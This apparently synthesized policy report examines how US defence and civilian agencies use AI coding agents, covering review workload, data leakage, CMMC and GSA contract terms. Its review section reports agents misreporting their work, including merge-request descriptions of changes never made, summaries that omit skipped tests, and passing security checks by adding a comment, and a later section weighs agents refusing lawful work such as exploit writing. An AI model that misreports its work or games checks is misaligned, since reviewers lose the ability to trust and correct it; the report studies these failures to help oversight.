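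The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap without closing it. Twenty pairs of tasks is a small sample, but the effect was large and appeared in all five models, including the newest in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

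An agent that builds on old software may copy its flaws, including ones that nobody has found in years of use. This is a problem for organisations such as the Air Force Sustainment Center, which wants agents to build on its decades of trusted code. Secure examples, by contrast, made the agents' web applications more secure. Teams would therefore benefit from fixing known flaws before giving an agent access to the repository.

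### Forty hours of review in a sixteen-hour day

If a team runs 10 agents that each open 12 merge requests a day, and a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 120 requests takes 40 reviewer-hours a day. A team with only 16 reviewer-hours a day (two people reviewing all day, or four for half the day) cannot carefully review them all.

| Choice | What happens each day |
|---|---|
| Keep reviews at 20 minutes and hold the rest | The team reviews 48 requests, and 72 join the queue |
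| Keep reviews at 20 minutes and merge the rest | 72 requests go in unread |
| Review everything | Each request gets 8 minutes |
| Run fewer agents | Four agents open 48 requests, and the team can review them all |

After two working weeks, the queue contains 720 requests. Even if the agents stopped, the team would need another 15 working days to clear it. By then, many of the requests would conflict with newer changes.

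Twelve requests a day per agent is an assumption, and some teams will see fewer. The Fable 5 users in Hua's study opened about five a day each. Ten developers working at that rate would still need almost 17 reviewer-hours a day. If reviewers send back a quarter of the 120 requests and each returns once, the team needs 50 reviewer-hours a day instead of 40.

Code.mil's AI4SDLC Working Group warns that when reviewers can't keep up with AI output, the person in the loop provides "compliance theater, not assurance". Code.mil advises teams to monitor the ratio of reviews to AI output and to set targets for review speed.

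Neither measure would expose a team that gives every request eight minutes, because its ratio would be perfect and its reviews would be fast. Pentagon rules require a person to approve AI changes to critical functions, but an approval looks the same in the repository whether the reviewer spent two minutes on it or forty. A manager should also look at the time spent per review and at the rejection rate, which Code.mil lists among its metrics. Occasionally planting known faults in requests that cannot reach the live system would show whether reviewers still catch them.

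### How carefully people check

Many developers merge agents' work without involving anyone else. Hua examined 2,019 merge requests and found that authors had merged 95% of them on their own and that 90% had no approval from another account. The median time from opening a request to merging it was under half an hour.

These were public projects, and many developers were working in their own repositories, where there may have been nobody else to review the code. They may also have read the code themselves before opening the pull request. A defence team whose repository enforces a second approval would get a better figure, but that figure would not measure how closely the second person read the code.

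Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, is an obvious risk here, but there is little direct evidence from code review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects that still need controlled and field studies.

In the most relevant experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed code with an AI-written review as a starting point. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that they concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that they found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Today's models write better reviews, but this might well make people even less inclined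 to look for problems the AI missed. A team could partly avoid this by having reviewers read the code before the AI's comments.

Heavy reviewing loads may also weaken reviewers' skills over time. Some practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) argue that people who skim large volumes of AI code learn less from it, and so become worse at reviewing. This claim is opinion rather than measurement, but it is plausible, and it would be a particular problem for government offices that depend on a few experienced reviewers.

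### What could take the load off reviewers?

**Reviewing by risk.** A team can spend its time where a mistake would do the most harm. If 24 of the 120 daily requests are critical and each gets 30 minutes, they take up 12 of the 16 hours. In the remaining four hours, the team can review 12 of the other 96 requests, or one in eight. A dangerous change wrongly classed as routine then has a seven-in-eight chance of being merged unread.

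The size of a code change doesn't show how dangerous it is. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The change could leave a request pointing to memory that curl had already released.

**Tests and scanners.** Automated checks can cover all 120 requests without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But a test covers only what somebody thought to test, which is why much of the code in the study by Wu and colleagues could work and still be insecure. Tests can also be badly designed. The researchers had to rewrite the existing security tests for the vulnerabilities they studied because many inspected the text of the code without running it, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding a particular comment.

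When agents write the tests, somebody has to check those too. Code.mil suggests counting the tests that refer to functions that don't exist and tracking mutation scores, which measure how many small, deliberately planted faults the tests catch. Software can do both, but a person still has to decide what score is good enough for a payroll system or a weapon.

A second AI can now be a useful reviewer. Yang and colleagues gave eight models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and credited a model only if it explained the cause correctly. The weakest model found 32.5% of the flaws and the strongest 78.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% at an estimated cost of $0.44 per change, so it could check the team's 120 daily requests for about $53. Such a check is well worth the money, because all of these flaws had made it into major projects.

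However, adding more AI reviewers soon stops helping. The three leading models together found about nine in ten flaws, but all eight together still missed 23, far more than if their errors were unrelated. Nadella's advice to check one model with another is sound up to a point, but different models evidently miss some of the same flaws.

In 68% of its misses, the AI reviewer reported a problem in the file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause, so a developer who trusted the report might fix the wrong thing. The researchers did not measure false alarms, which a person also has to read.

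Whether a tool is marketed for security is a poor guide to how well it finds flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the company's general coding tool running the same model. Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 points more than the general tool used for comparison, at about ten times the typical cost. Agencies should test a checker on their own past vulnerabilities before relying on it.

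For a small, critical piece of code, such as an access check or an encryption routine, a team can go beyond testing and use formal proof. Someone writes a precise mathematical specification of what the code must do, and a program checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. AI models can now write many of these proofs, so the shortage of specialists matters less than it used to.

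A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, though. A team could prove that the account lock discussed earlier works as specified, and people could still use it to lock out their colleagues. A person has to notice that the specification is a bad idea. The proof may also need redoing when the code changes, so this method is poorly suited to parts that agents edit every day.

A team with 16 reviewer-hours could reasonably run tests, scanners and an AI reviewer on every change, and reserve its human reviewers for critical changes and a random sample of the rest. It should also limit how many requests its agents may have open at once, because otherwise they will keep adding to the queue however good the checks are.

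### Why an agent's report is not a log

A reviewer with eight minutes will be tempted to read the agent's summary instead of the code. Summaries are usually accurate, but Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that 1.7% of the 23,247 agent merge requests they studied had descriptions seriously inconsistent with the code. The most common fault was describing a change that the agent had not made. At that rate, 120 requests a day would include about two misleading descriptions. Projects accepted 28.3% of the requests with seriously inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80% of those with more accurate ones, so reviewers may well notice many of these faults when they have time to look.

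A report can also mislead by omission, which is harder to spot than a false statement. Suppose an agent has to test a payroll update and the test data file is missing. The agent might skip the tests that need the file, run the others and report that they all passed. That report would be true, but it would lead the reviewer to think that every test had run. The pipeline's log would show the missing-file error or the number of tests skipped, because ordinary software, rather than the agent, records each command as it runs.

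Asking an agent about its work is still useful. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code the agents had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A direct question can therefore reveal a problem that the agent left out of its summary. Reviewers can then check any flaw the agent reports, but a report of no flaws is weak evidence that the code is safe.

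Logs record what happened, so a reviewer will notice a missing step only if they know what should have happened. A team can address this by having the pipeline, not the agent, list the completed checks on each merge request, and by blocking the merge if a required check did not run.

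## Where do the code and prompts go?

Most commercial coding agents send what they read to a model on another company's computers. The Pentagon's September instruction bars putting non-public code into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. Contractors who work on their own networks follow older rules, which are looser about where a model may run.

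### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer types one sentence asking an agent why a logistics application sometimes orders the same spare part twice. The agent adds the project's instruction file, a list of folders, the files it opens and the output of each command it runs.

| Stage | What passes through | Who may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Source code, configuration, file names, test data, perhaps a stored password | The developer, local administrators, anyone who can open the agent's saved sessions |
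| Tool vendor's servers (some tools skip this stage) | The prompt, selected code, account details, usage data, crash reports | The tool vendor and its cloud host |
| Model host | The full text of each request | The company that runs the model |
| Subcontractors and connected services | Search queries, error messages, package names, monitoring data | Each of those companies, under its own terms |
| Return trip | Proposed code, commands and explanations | The same companies, in reverse order |

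A model doesn't retain earlier requests by itself, so the agent normally resends the conversation at each step. If the agent opens a configuration file that contains the database password, the password may leave the network ten or twenty times. Deleting the conversation afterwards doesn't retrieve the copies already sent, so the developer should change the password.

Encryption protects text in transit and on disk, but the model needs readable text. The *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* from PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage, recommends end-to-end encryption for defence contractors' communication and collaboration. Such encryption suits messages between two people, but an ordinary hosted model can't answer a request that its host can't decrypt.

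The connected services are easy to overlook. An agent that gets stuck may search the web for an error message that includes the name of an internal server. Code.mil advises teams to establish whether each model runs locally, in a cloud or both, and to strictly control what leaves the network. It also tells them to version, audit and protect prompts as they would code. This is sensible, because an attacker who read a prompt such as "fix the login bypass in the depot portal" would know where to look.

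### Why harmless pieces can be sensitive together

Military source code is controlled even if it contains no secret data. An engineer who reads the program that schedules a radar's pulses, for example, could learn much of what a design document would reveal. DoW labels such code controlled technical information, a category that also covers build scripts, test data, design documents and the software bill of materials, so a prompt that contains only a list of components may be controlled too.

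Other code can be sensitive when combined. One request to the logistics agent might mention a depot, another a part number and a third a delivery date. An outsider would learn little from any one of these, but might work out from a few hundred of them which aircraft a unit is repairing and when it expects to finish.

Operations security is the practice of denying an adversary small clues of this kind. DoW requires software teams to apply it but doesn't specify how many harmless details become sensitive when collected together. DoD's AI cybersecurity guide recommends that system owners evaluate an AI system's outputs at least at every re-authorization, to check whether the system holds new types of data or belongs at a different impact level. An agent that handles hundreds of requests a day could accumulate a revealing collection long before its next re-authorization.

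*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that contractors named the government's inconsistent marking of controlled information as a primary operational problem. A filter that only stops an agent from reading marked files will miss controlled files that lack markings. Teams would do better to decide for each repository whether an agent may read it, and to assume that military code is controlled unless an official has decided that it isn't.

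DoW also wants its components to separate controlled modules from those they could release. A team could then use a less restricted agent on the releasable modules, provided the agent cannot open the controlled ones.

### What the Pentagon's rule allows

Paragraph 3.6 covers all non-public department information, a broader category than controlled information. It names code, configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions, schematics and documentation. Staff may enter this information into a generative AI service only if the service is hosted on DoW information systems and approved for department personnel. The rule would cover the source code of an office's internal lunch-booking page.

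A developer's ordinary subscription to a commercial agent fails both tests, even if the vendor promises not to train on the code. Installing the agent on a government laptop doesn't help if the model runs elsewhere, because an outside service still processes the code. A service that has the right approval and runs on a Pentagon network passes both tests.

A vendor's government cloud is harder to classify because the instruction's glossary does not define a "DoW information system". A cloud service that a component rents, authorizes and controls is probably part of one, but a vendor's shared government service might not be. The paragraph also cites two older instructions on approval, one of which covers the security of non-Pentagon systems that handle the department's unclassified information, so the drafters may have meant to leave room for some contractor-run services. A component that wants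 to rely on that reading should get the chief information officer's agreement in writing.

The required contract guarantee against outside training also has gaps. Its wording, that data and prompts "are not shared or used for training any public or DoW-external models", could bar the vendor from sharing them at all, or only from sharing them for training. On the first reading, a tool vendor would need an exception to pass a prompt to another company's model.

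The guarantee doesn't cover storage. A vendor could keep prompts for a month, let its staff read some of them to look for abuse, and still keep its promise about training. So contracts should state how long each company keeps the data and who may open it. The guarantee also allows the data to be used to train models inside the department. Such a model might reproduce part of one program's code for a developer on another program who has no need to see it.

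Harper links these rules to officials' concern about leaks through commercial AI tools. Components must connect their software inventories to systems that detect unauthorized software. These systems should find an installed agent, but they may miss code pasted into a website. DoW also prohibits unapproved click-through licences, the terms a user accepts by pressing a button, so a developer can't agree to a vendor's data policy on the department's behalf.

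### Contractors on their own networks

A company that writes code on its own computers first checks its contract, where the main clause is 252.204-7012 of DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Schwabe's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* lists the clause's main duties as safeguarding covered defence information, reporting cyber incidents within 72 hours, preserving affected media and passing the clause on to subcontractors. Covered defence information includes controlled technical information, so the clause applies to most military code.

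The contractor's own systems must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. An outside cloud service that handles the information must meet security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. Only the NIST requirements apply if the contractor runs a model on its own server, but both sets apply if its agent calls a hosted model.

A service without FedRAMP approval can try to prove that it is equivalent, but PreVeil notes that it can't have any unfinished fixes, although approved services can. FedRAMP has meanwhile replaced the grades that the clause depends on. Waldron (2026), who heads a trade group for government suppliers, asked the Pentagon in August to align its rules with FedRAMP's new ones.

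A contractor could therefore comply with the clause by sending controlled code to a suitably approved commercial cloud. If a component copied paragraph 3.6 into the contract word for word, the same arrangement might breach the contract, because the service would not reside on a DoW system. Contractors should ask about this before work starts, since changing tools mid-project would be expensive.

The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors follow these rules. A final rule put the program into defence contracts (Federal Register, 2025). The first phase began in November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. A second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have brought in outside assessors for many companies that handle controlled information.

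The Pentagon suspended that phase on July 13. For now, according to the Department of War, program offices may require only self-assessments, and the government will inspect selected companies itself. At the level for controlled information, a company assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* notes that the suspension came by memo and did not change the regulation, so the department could presumably bring back outside assessments without writing a new rule. Arnold & Porter's *Reassessing CMMC* (2026) explains that the duties under the older clause also continue.

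The argument for the suspension is cost. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that CMMC hit small and medium-sized firms "inappropriately hard", and that more than half of about 1,100 responses to a request for comments supported a pause. The outside assessors, who had a business interest in the answer, fairly asked how contractors would now prove their compliance. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

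Coding agents make a self-assessment easier to get wrong, because a developer may switch on an agent after the company has assessed its network, and the agent may send code to a service that nobody assessed. OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* warned earlier this year that all but three of the popular commercial AI tools lacked FedRAMP approval. A company that affirms its compliance while employees send controlled information to such tools risks a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. The warning is sound, although OSIbeyond sells compliance services. More tools may have gained approval since, but an approval often covers only one edition of a product, so a contractor has to check which edition its developers use.

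Pasting controlled code into an unapproved chatbot could count as a reportable incident, because the clause's definition of a compromise includes disclosure to unauthorized people. A company has 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it, but if it doesn't log its agents' traffic, it may never discover the leak and so never report it.

The CMMC review is still under way. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Davies wants to replace occasional checks with continuous ones. This would suit coding agents, because a vendor can change where a tool sends data with a single update.

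### The AI security framework that Congress ordered

In Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements specifically for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* describes a cybersecurity framework for the department's AI and machine-learning technology, with requirements that balance costs and benefits. According to Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, the framework will add to contractors' existing duties and address attacks that ordinary controls handle poorly, such as poisoned training data.

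Nearly a year later, the Pentagon has not publicly issued the framework, though the law sets no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the department had to plan its own timeline and update Congress by June 16, 2026. A related review of how the department secures its AI was due by August 31 under Section 1512, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Contractors can't tell from either date when new requirements will appear in their contracts. CMMC requirements, which began with a law for fiscal 2020, took years to appear in them.

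The framework may also exclude many users of coding agents. It will apply to companies with Pentagon contracts to develop, deploy, store or host the AI it covers. This would include a company that hosts a coding model for the Pentagon, but might not include one that only uses an agent to write a payroll program, even though the agent has access to the same code.

Congress may add more duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

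### Three places to run the model

An organization can run a coding agent through the vendor's ordinary service, in a government cloud, or on a disconnected network. The choice affects speed and maintenance as well as secrecy.

| | Vendor's ordinary service | Government cloud | Disconnected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | The vendor, its hosts and some of their support staff | The agency's administrators and the host's authorized staff; sometimes the model vendor | The organization's own administrators and cleared contractors |
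| When new models arrive | Often on release day | After the host adds the model and security staff check it | When somebody approves the model and carries it in |
| Who patches the system | The vendor | The host patches the service; the agency looks after its own settings and developers' machines | The organization or its support contractor |
| Non-public Pentagon code | Not allowed, on the plain reading | Allowed if the service is approved and counts as a DoW system | Allowed if approved |

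Products can take a long time to reach a government cloud, as ChatGPT Mil did, and coding products may arrive later than general ones, though some are already available there. In a catalogue of AI tools for the Army, the consultancy Deloitte lists Ask Sage, a service for generating code and analysing documents, at IL2 to IL5, but tells readers to verify its current approval before use. Deloitte also lists Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's government cloud, but that entry may be out of date because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

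A disconnected network gives the best protection against leaks to outside companies. Intelligence Community News' *Builders at the Frontline* recommends hardened environments with limited network access for agents in classified development. But some vendors may refuse to hand over copies of their best models to run on such a network. If nobody installs updates, developers may end up with an old agent with publicly known security flaws. Isolation also gives little protection against insiders, who may be able to read colleagues' prompts on the same network.

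For most controlled but unclassified code, a government cloud is the sensible default. Disconnected systems make sense for classified work, or where a leak would do enough harm to justify using an older model. A contractor might use a vendor's ordinary service for code that is already public.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Even in a government cloud, the host's staff need some access to keep the service running. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, including some that held IL4 and IL5 data. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent their commands to a "digital escort", a worker in the United States with a security clearance, who entered the commands.

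The arrangement depended on the escort to recognize a harmful command. According to ProPublica, many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience. They could check that an engineer had a repair ticket, but often couldn't tell whether a script did what the engineer said it did.

Microsoft replied that its overseas engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the Pentagon mentioned escorted access but not that some engineers were in China. Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using teams in China to support the Pentagon's cloud.

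Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review in July. In August he announced that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, would require an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers, and was investigating whether the engineers had done any damage. The department then barred cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* advises contractors to verify the citizenship of everyone working on the Pentagon's cloud contracts.

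There is no public evidence that an engineer used the escort system to steal data or plant harmful code. But an unskilled escort would probably not have noticed, so the lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that the system was safe. Barring engineers in China removes one serious risk, but it doesn't improve escorts' ability to read commands. Before an agency sends code to a hosted agent, it should ask whether support staff can open prompts, where they work, and whether their supervisors understand the work. The agency's own developers also need to understand an agent's commands if they approve them.

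### Logs are copies of the code

Code.mil recommends recording prompts, model outputs and agent actions, which an investigator may need later. A complete log will therefore contain large parts of the source code, so it is controlled if the code is. It will also contain any passwords the agent read.

Teams can easily overlook an agent's logs when they protect the repository. Many organizations send logs to a central monitoring system, sometimes run by an outside company, where more people can read them. A contractor that keeps its code on an approved system but sends its agent's logs to an unapproved one has still sent controlled code to an unapproved system.

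DoW requires components to mark and protect evidence packages and related telemetry that contain sensitive information, and to minimise the personal information in them. Measurements that identify a developer may also fall under the Privacy Act. An agent's log can show when a named person worked, what they struggled with and how often they accepted bad code, so managers will be tempted to use it in performance reviews. Developers who expect this may switch to unlogged tools.

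A zero-retention agreement, under which the vendor keeps no prompts after answering them, reduces the harm from a breach at the vendor. It also leaves the vendor with little to give an investigator, so the agency has to keep its own copy. Components must follow approved schedules for managing the records their software creates, so they can't delete the logs just because storage runs short. After a cyber incident, the defence clause requires contractors to preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days.

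When a subscription ends, the agency needs its data back and the vendor's copies destroyed. DoW recommends that contracts cover this but doesn't require it. The contract should name backups and subcontractors' copies, because a vendor may otherwise delete only the live account.

A practical compromise is to keep two logs. The first would record the user, time, model version, commands with any secrets removed, and a digital fingerprint of each file the agent read. The team could keep this log for years, though it would still need handling as a sensitive record. The second would hold the full prompts and outputs for a shorter period that fits the records schedule, in a store as well protected as the repository. A team working on weapons software might keep the full text much longer, because a fault may not show up until the system has been in service for years.

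## Who sets the terms of use, the buyer or the vendor?

Vendors usually set the initial terms in their standard licences, and government buyers then try to override parts of them. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a licence that would have let the government use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose, whatever the vendor's own rules. It withdrew that licence in June, and a narrower clause took effect on October 19. The Pentagon, meanwhile, has told its officials to demand any-lawful-use terms. Such terms are harder to apply to coding agents, because a limit on what an agent will do may be a vendor's policy, a technical safeguard or both.

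### How a usage policy reaches the government

A vendor's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its product. Under the licence, customers who break the policy can lose access. An agency that accepts the vendor's standard licence also accepts the policy, unless the contract overrides it.

Vendors also build limits into the product. They train models to refuse some requests, add standing instructions and filters, and suspend accounts that look suspicious. A contract can cancel the written policy, but the agent may keep refusing until someone changes the software.

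A coding agent often comes with two sets of terms. Suppose a company maintains a benefits website for a civilian agency under a GSA contract. Its developers use a commercial coding agent whose vendor rents the model from another company. The model maker's policy binds the agent's vendor, and the vendor's own terms bind the website company.

Government terms have to travel up the same chain. Prime contractors do this through "flowdown", copying a clause into their agreements with subcontractors. But the other company has to agree, and a model maker with thousands of customers has little reason to rewrite its terms for one small subscription. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. The Coalition for Common Sense in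 Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, similarly argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most prime contractors only integrate or use a model and cannot compel its maker to comply.

The coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the problem is real. A prime contractor that signs anyway is promising something it can neither deliver nor check. It could instead find a vendor that already offers suitable government terms, or run a model on its own servers if a good enough one is available.

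### What the White House budget office asked for

GSA's clause grew out of two memoranda that OMB issued on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems, so they don't cover much of the Pentagon's software.

The strictest rules in M-25-21, including testing before use and a written impact assessment, apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A coding agent that maintains a benefits website would rarely meet that definition, but an AI system it helped build might.

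M-25-22 deals more directly with terms. It tells agencies to stop vendors from training public or commercial models on non-public agency data without consent, to avoid lock-in to one vendor, and to favour American AI. Neither memorandum tells agencies to override a vendor's usage policy.

### Two drafts and a final clause

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026. It acted under M-25-22, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), but the draft went much further than the memorandum. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or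 of the company behind the model. The clause would have taken precedence over any conflicting commercial terms.

The March draft also required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of award, all AI systems they used in performing the contract. It turned OMB's preference for American AI into a ban on non-American AI, including any AI component that a non-US entity made or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) objected that even American companies employ developers overseas and rely on open-source components from international communities.

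Vendors could soften these terms only if the agency and the contractor agreed to revise the licence for an individual order, and even then the disclosure duty and the ban on foreign AI could not be changed. A large vendor might therefore have negotiated the licence away order by order, while a small one accepted it.

GSA had planned to add the clause in the next update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the set of long-term contracts from which agencies order commercial products. After requests from industry, it left the clause out of that update and extended the comment period to April 3.

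The second draft, of June 17, covered government data in large language models instead of AI systems in general. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. GSA also replaced the American-only rule with a ban on models under a foreign government's control and models that an adversary government had developed or operated.

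Contractors gained other protections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exemption for trade secrets, a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, and explicit protection for material the contractor already owned.

The June draft was broader in other respects. It covered all GSA contracts, not only the Schedule, and replaced the single term "service provider" with four roles in the supply chain (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It would also have imposed duties on model developers with no part in the prime contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The click-through problem therefore remained.

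GSA announced the final version on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It is a "class deviation", an approved departure from the agency's regulations that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that formal rulemaking will follow, though no dates have been set, and that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA had planned to include the clause in the November 6 Schedule update.

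The final clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms. Will does not list a return of the broad licence among the changes since June. But the government may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems.

Whether the clause's obligations flow down to a subcontractor now depends on whether it handles government data. Nvidia had asked for this over the summer, arguing that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who developed the model. According to Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the definition of a subcontractor is still broad and includes any vendor that supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract and handles government data. A company that hosts the model behind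 a coding agent would seem to qualify, even if the agency has never dealt with it. The developer of a model that a contractor runs on its own servers would not, because the developer never receives the data.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the June draft of the GSA AI clause, and the possible exclusion of open-source AI was a major complaint, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Prime contractors no longer have to pass the foreign-control rules down for fully open models, whose training data and code are public. There is no such exception for open-weight models, for which only the numbers learned in training are public, although many of the models that a contractor could run on its own servers are open-weight.

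### A company that uses an agent but doesn't sell it

The company with the benefits website delivers code to the agency, but it doesn't sell the coding agent or give the agency access to it. The three versions of the clause each treat the company quite differently.

| Question | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clause cover the company? | Probably | Arguable | Normally not |
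| Must it disclose the agent? | Within 30 days of award | If covered, within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets another date | Not under this clause |
| What licence must it grant? | Any lawful government purpose | If covered, use within the scope of the contract | None |
| May the model be foreign? | No | If covered, only without foreign government control | Not limited by this clause |

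In March, GSA told contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". A contract to maintain a website isn't obviously one of those, but the clause also covered AI that a contractor used to do the work. Jenner & Block read it that way in *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), and Baker Botts named coding assistants among the tools it could affect.

On that reading, the website company would have had to grant the government a licence to the agent, which it has no right to do because it only rents the agent. The government would have owned the agent's outputs and logs. It might also have owned the project's instruction file, because "custom development" included configurations that a contractor made specifically for the government.

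The June draft applied where a language model would process government data, which the agent would do as soon as it opened the website's repository. GSA made an exception for language-model functions that were "incidental" to the main purpose of the purchase. The company could argue that the agency was buying a website and the agent was only incidental. That argument is weaker if the agent writes most of the site, and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) noted that the draft also covered contractors that used a language model for the primary purpose of performing the contract. GSA didn't define "incidental", so two companies doing the same work could reasonably have disagreed about whether the exception applied.

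The final clause does not apply if the company uses the model only on its internal systems. The contracting officer can still decide to cover a particular tool, and the company may not qualify for the exclusion if the agent runs inside the agency's pipeline or agency staff can open its sessions.

This spares small companies from making a promise they couldn't keep, but an agency may receive a website written mostly by an AI agent without learning which agent wrote it or which companies received the code. Disclosure was probably the most useful duty in the March draft, and one of the easiest to meet.

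### The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put standard "any lawful use" language into its AI service contracts within 180 days. This language lets the department use the AI for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's policy forbids it. Baker Botts pointed out that GSA's draft March licence would have required the same of every AI vendor on its Schedule. GSA published the draft in the same week that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the terms, a dispute covered in the next section.

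The two buyers' terms have since diverged. A Pentagon office that orders an agent through a GSA contract may start with narrower rights than one that signs its own agreement, unless it negotiates broader ones.

The January direction concerns AI services that the department buys and doesn't change the terms of a contractor's own subscription. If a vendor's ordinary policy bans weapons development, a contractor that uses the vendor's agent to write weapons software could lose its account in the middle of the project, even if the Pentagon has any-lawful-use terms with the same vendor. Companies that do such work should check the policy before they start.

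### The case for letting the government decide

Legislatures and courts limit what agencies may do, and voters can remove the politicians who run them, but nobody elected the managers who write a vendor's usage policy. Those managers can change the policy, and different vendors will set different limits, so an agency using models from three vendors could have three sets of rules for the same work. A company that sells the government a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, doesn't decide which programs the government may compile, and on this view the vendor of a coding agent shouldn't decide what the government may use it for.

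Some of this applies to coding agents. A military team that tests its own networks may need an agent to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. A vendor may block this lawful and useful work because criminals ask for the same thing. A badly timed refusal can also cause damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database to a new format could leave the system unusable until somebody finishes the job by hand.

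An "any lawful use" term settles very little about how an agent should behave. An agency may lawfully delete its own database, and the law gives almost no guidance on which credentials an agent should hold or when it should ask for confirmation. The term permits the Pentagon to use an agent on a weapons program, but someone still has to decide whether the agent is fit to work there unattended.

### When a refusal is a safeguard

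A vendor has reason to limit how its model is used, because it has usually tested the model more thoroughly than any customer and may know where it fails. Makers of ordinary equipment set limits for the same reason. A crane comes with a maximum load, and the buyer's legal authority to lift something heavier doesn't change what the crane can safely lift. A vendor may also have moral objections to some work, and the government can often buy from another company.

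Baker Botts argued that many refusals exist because the vendor has found subjects on which the model can't answer reliably. Under the March draft, a vendor might have had to remove those refusals and still keep the model's answers truthful.

The March wording was even worse for coding agents. GSA defined "data outputs" to include any "action produced by the AI System", and barred the system from refusing to produce them because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Read literally, this covers the commands an agent runs. At PocketOS, the agent's built-in instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. An agency could have called such an instruction a discretionary policy and demanded its removal.

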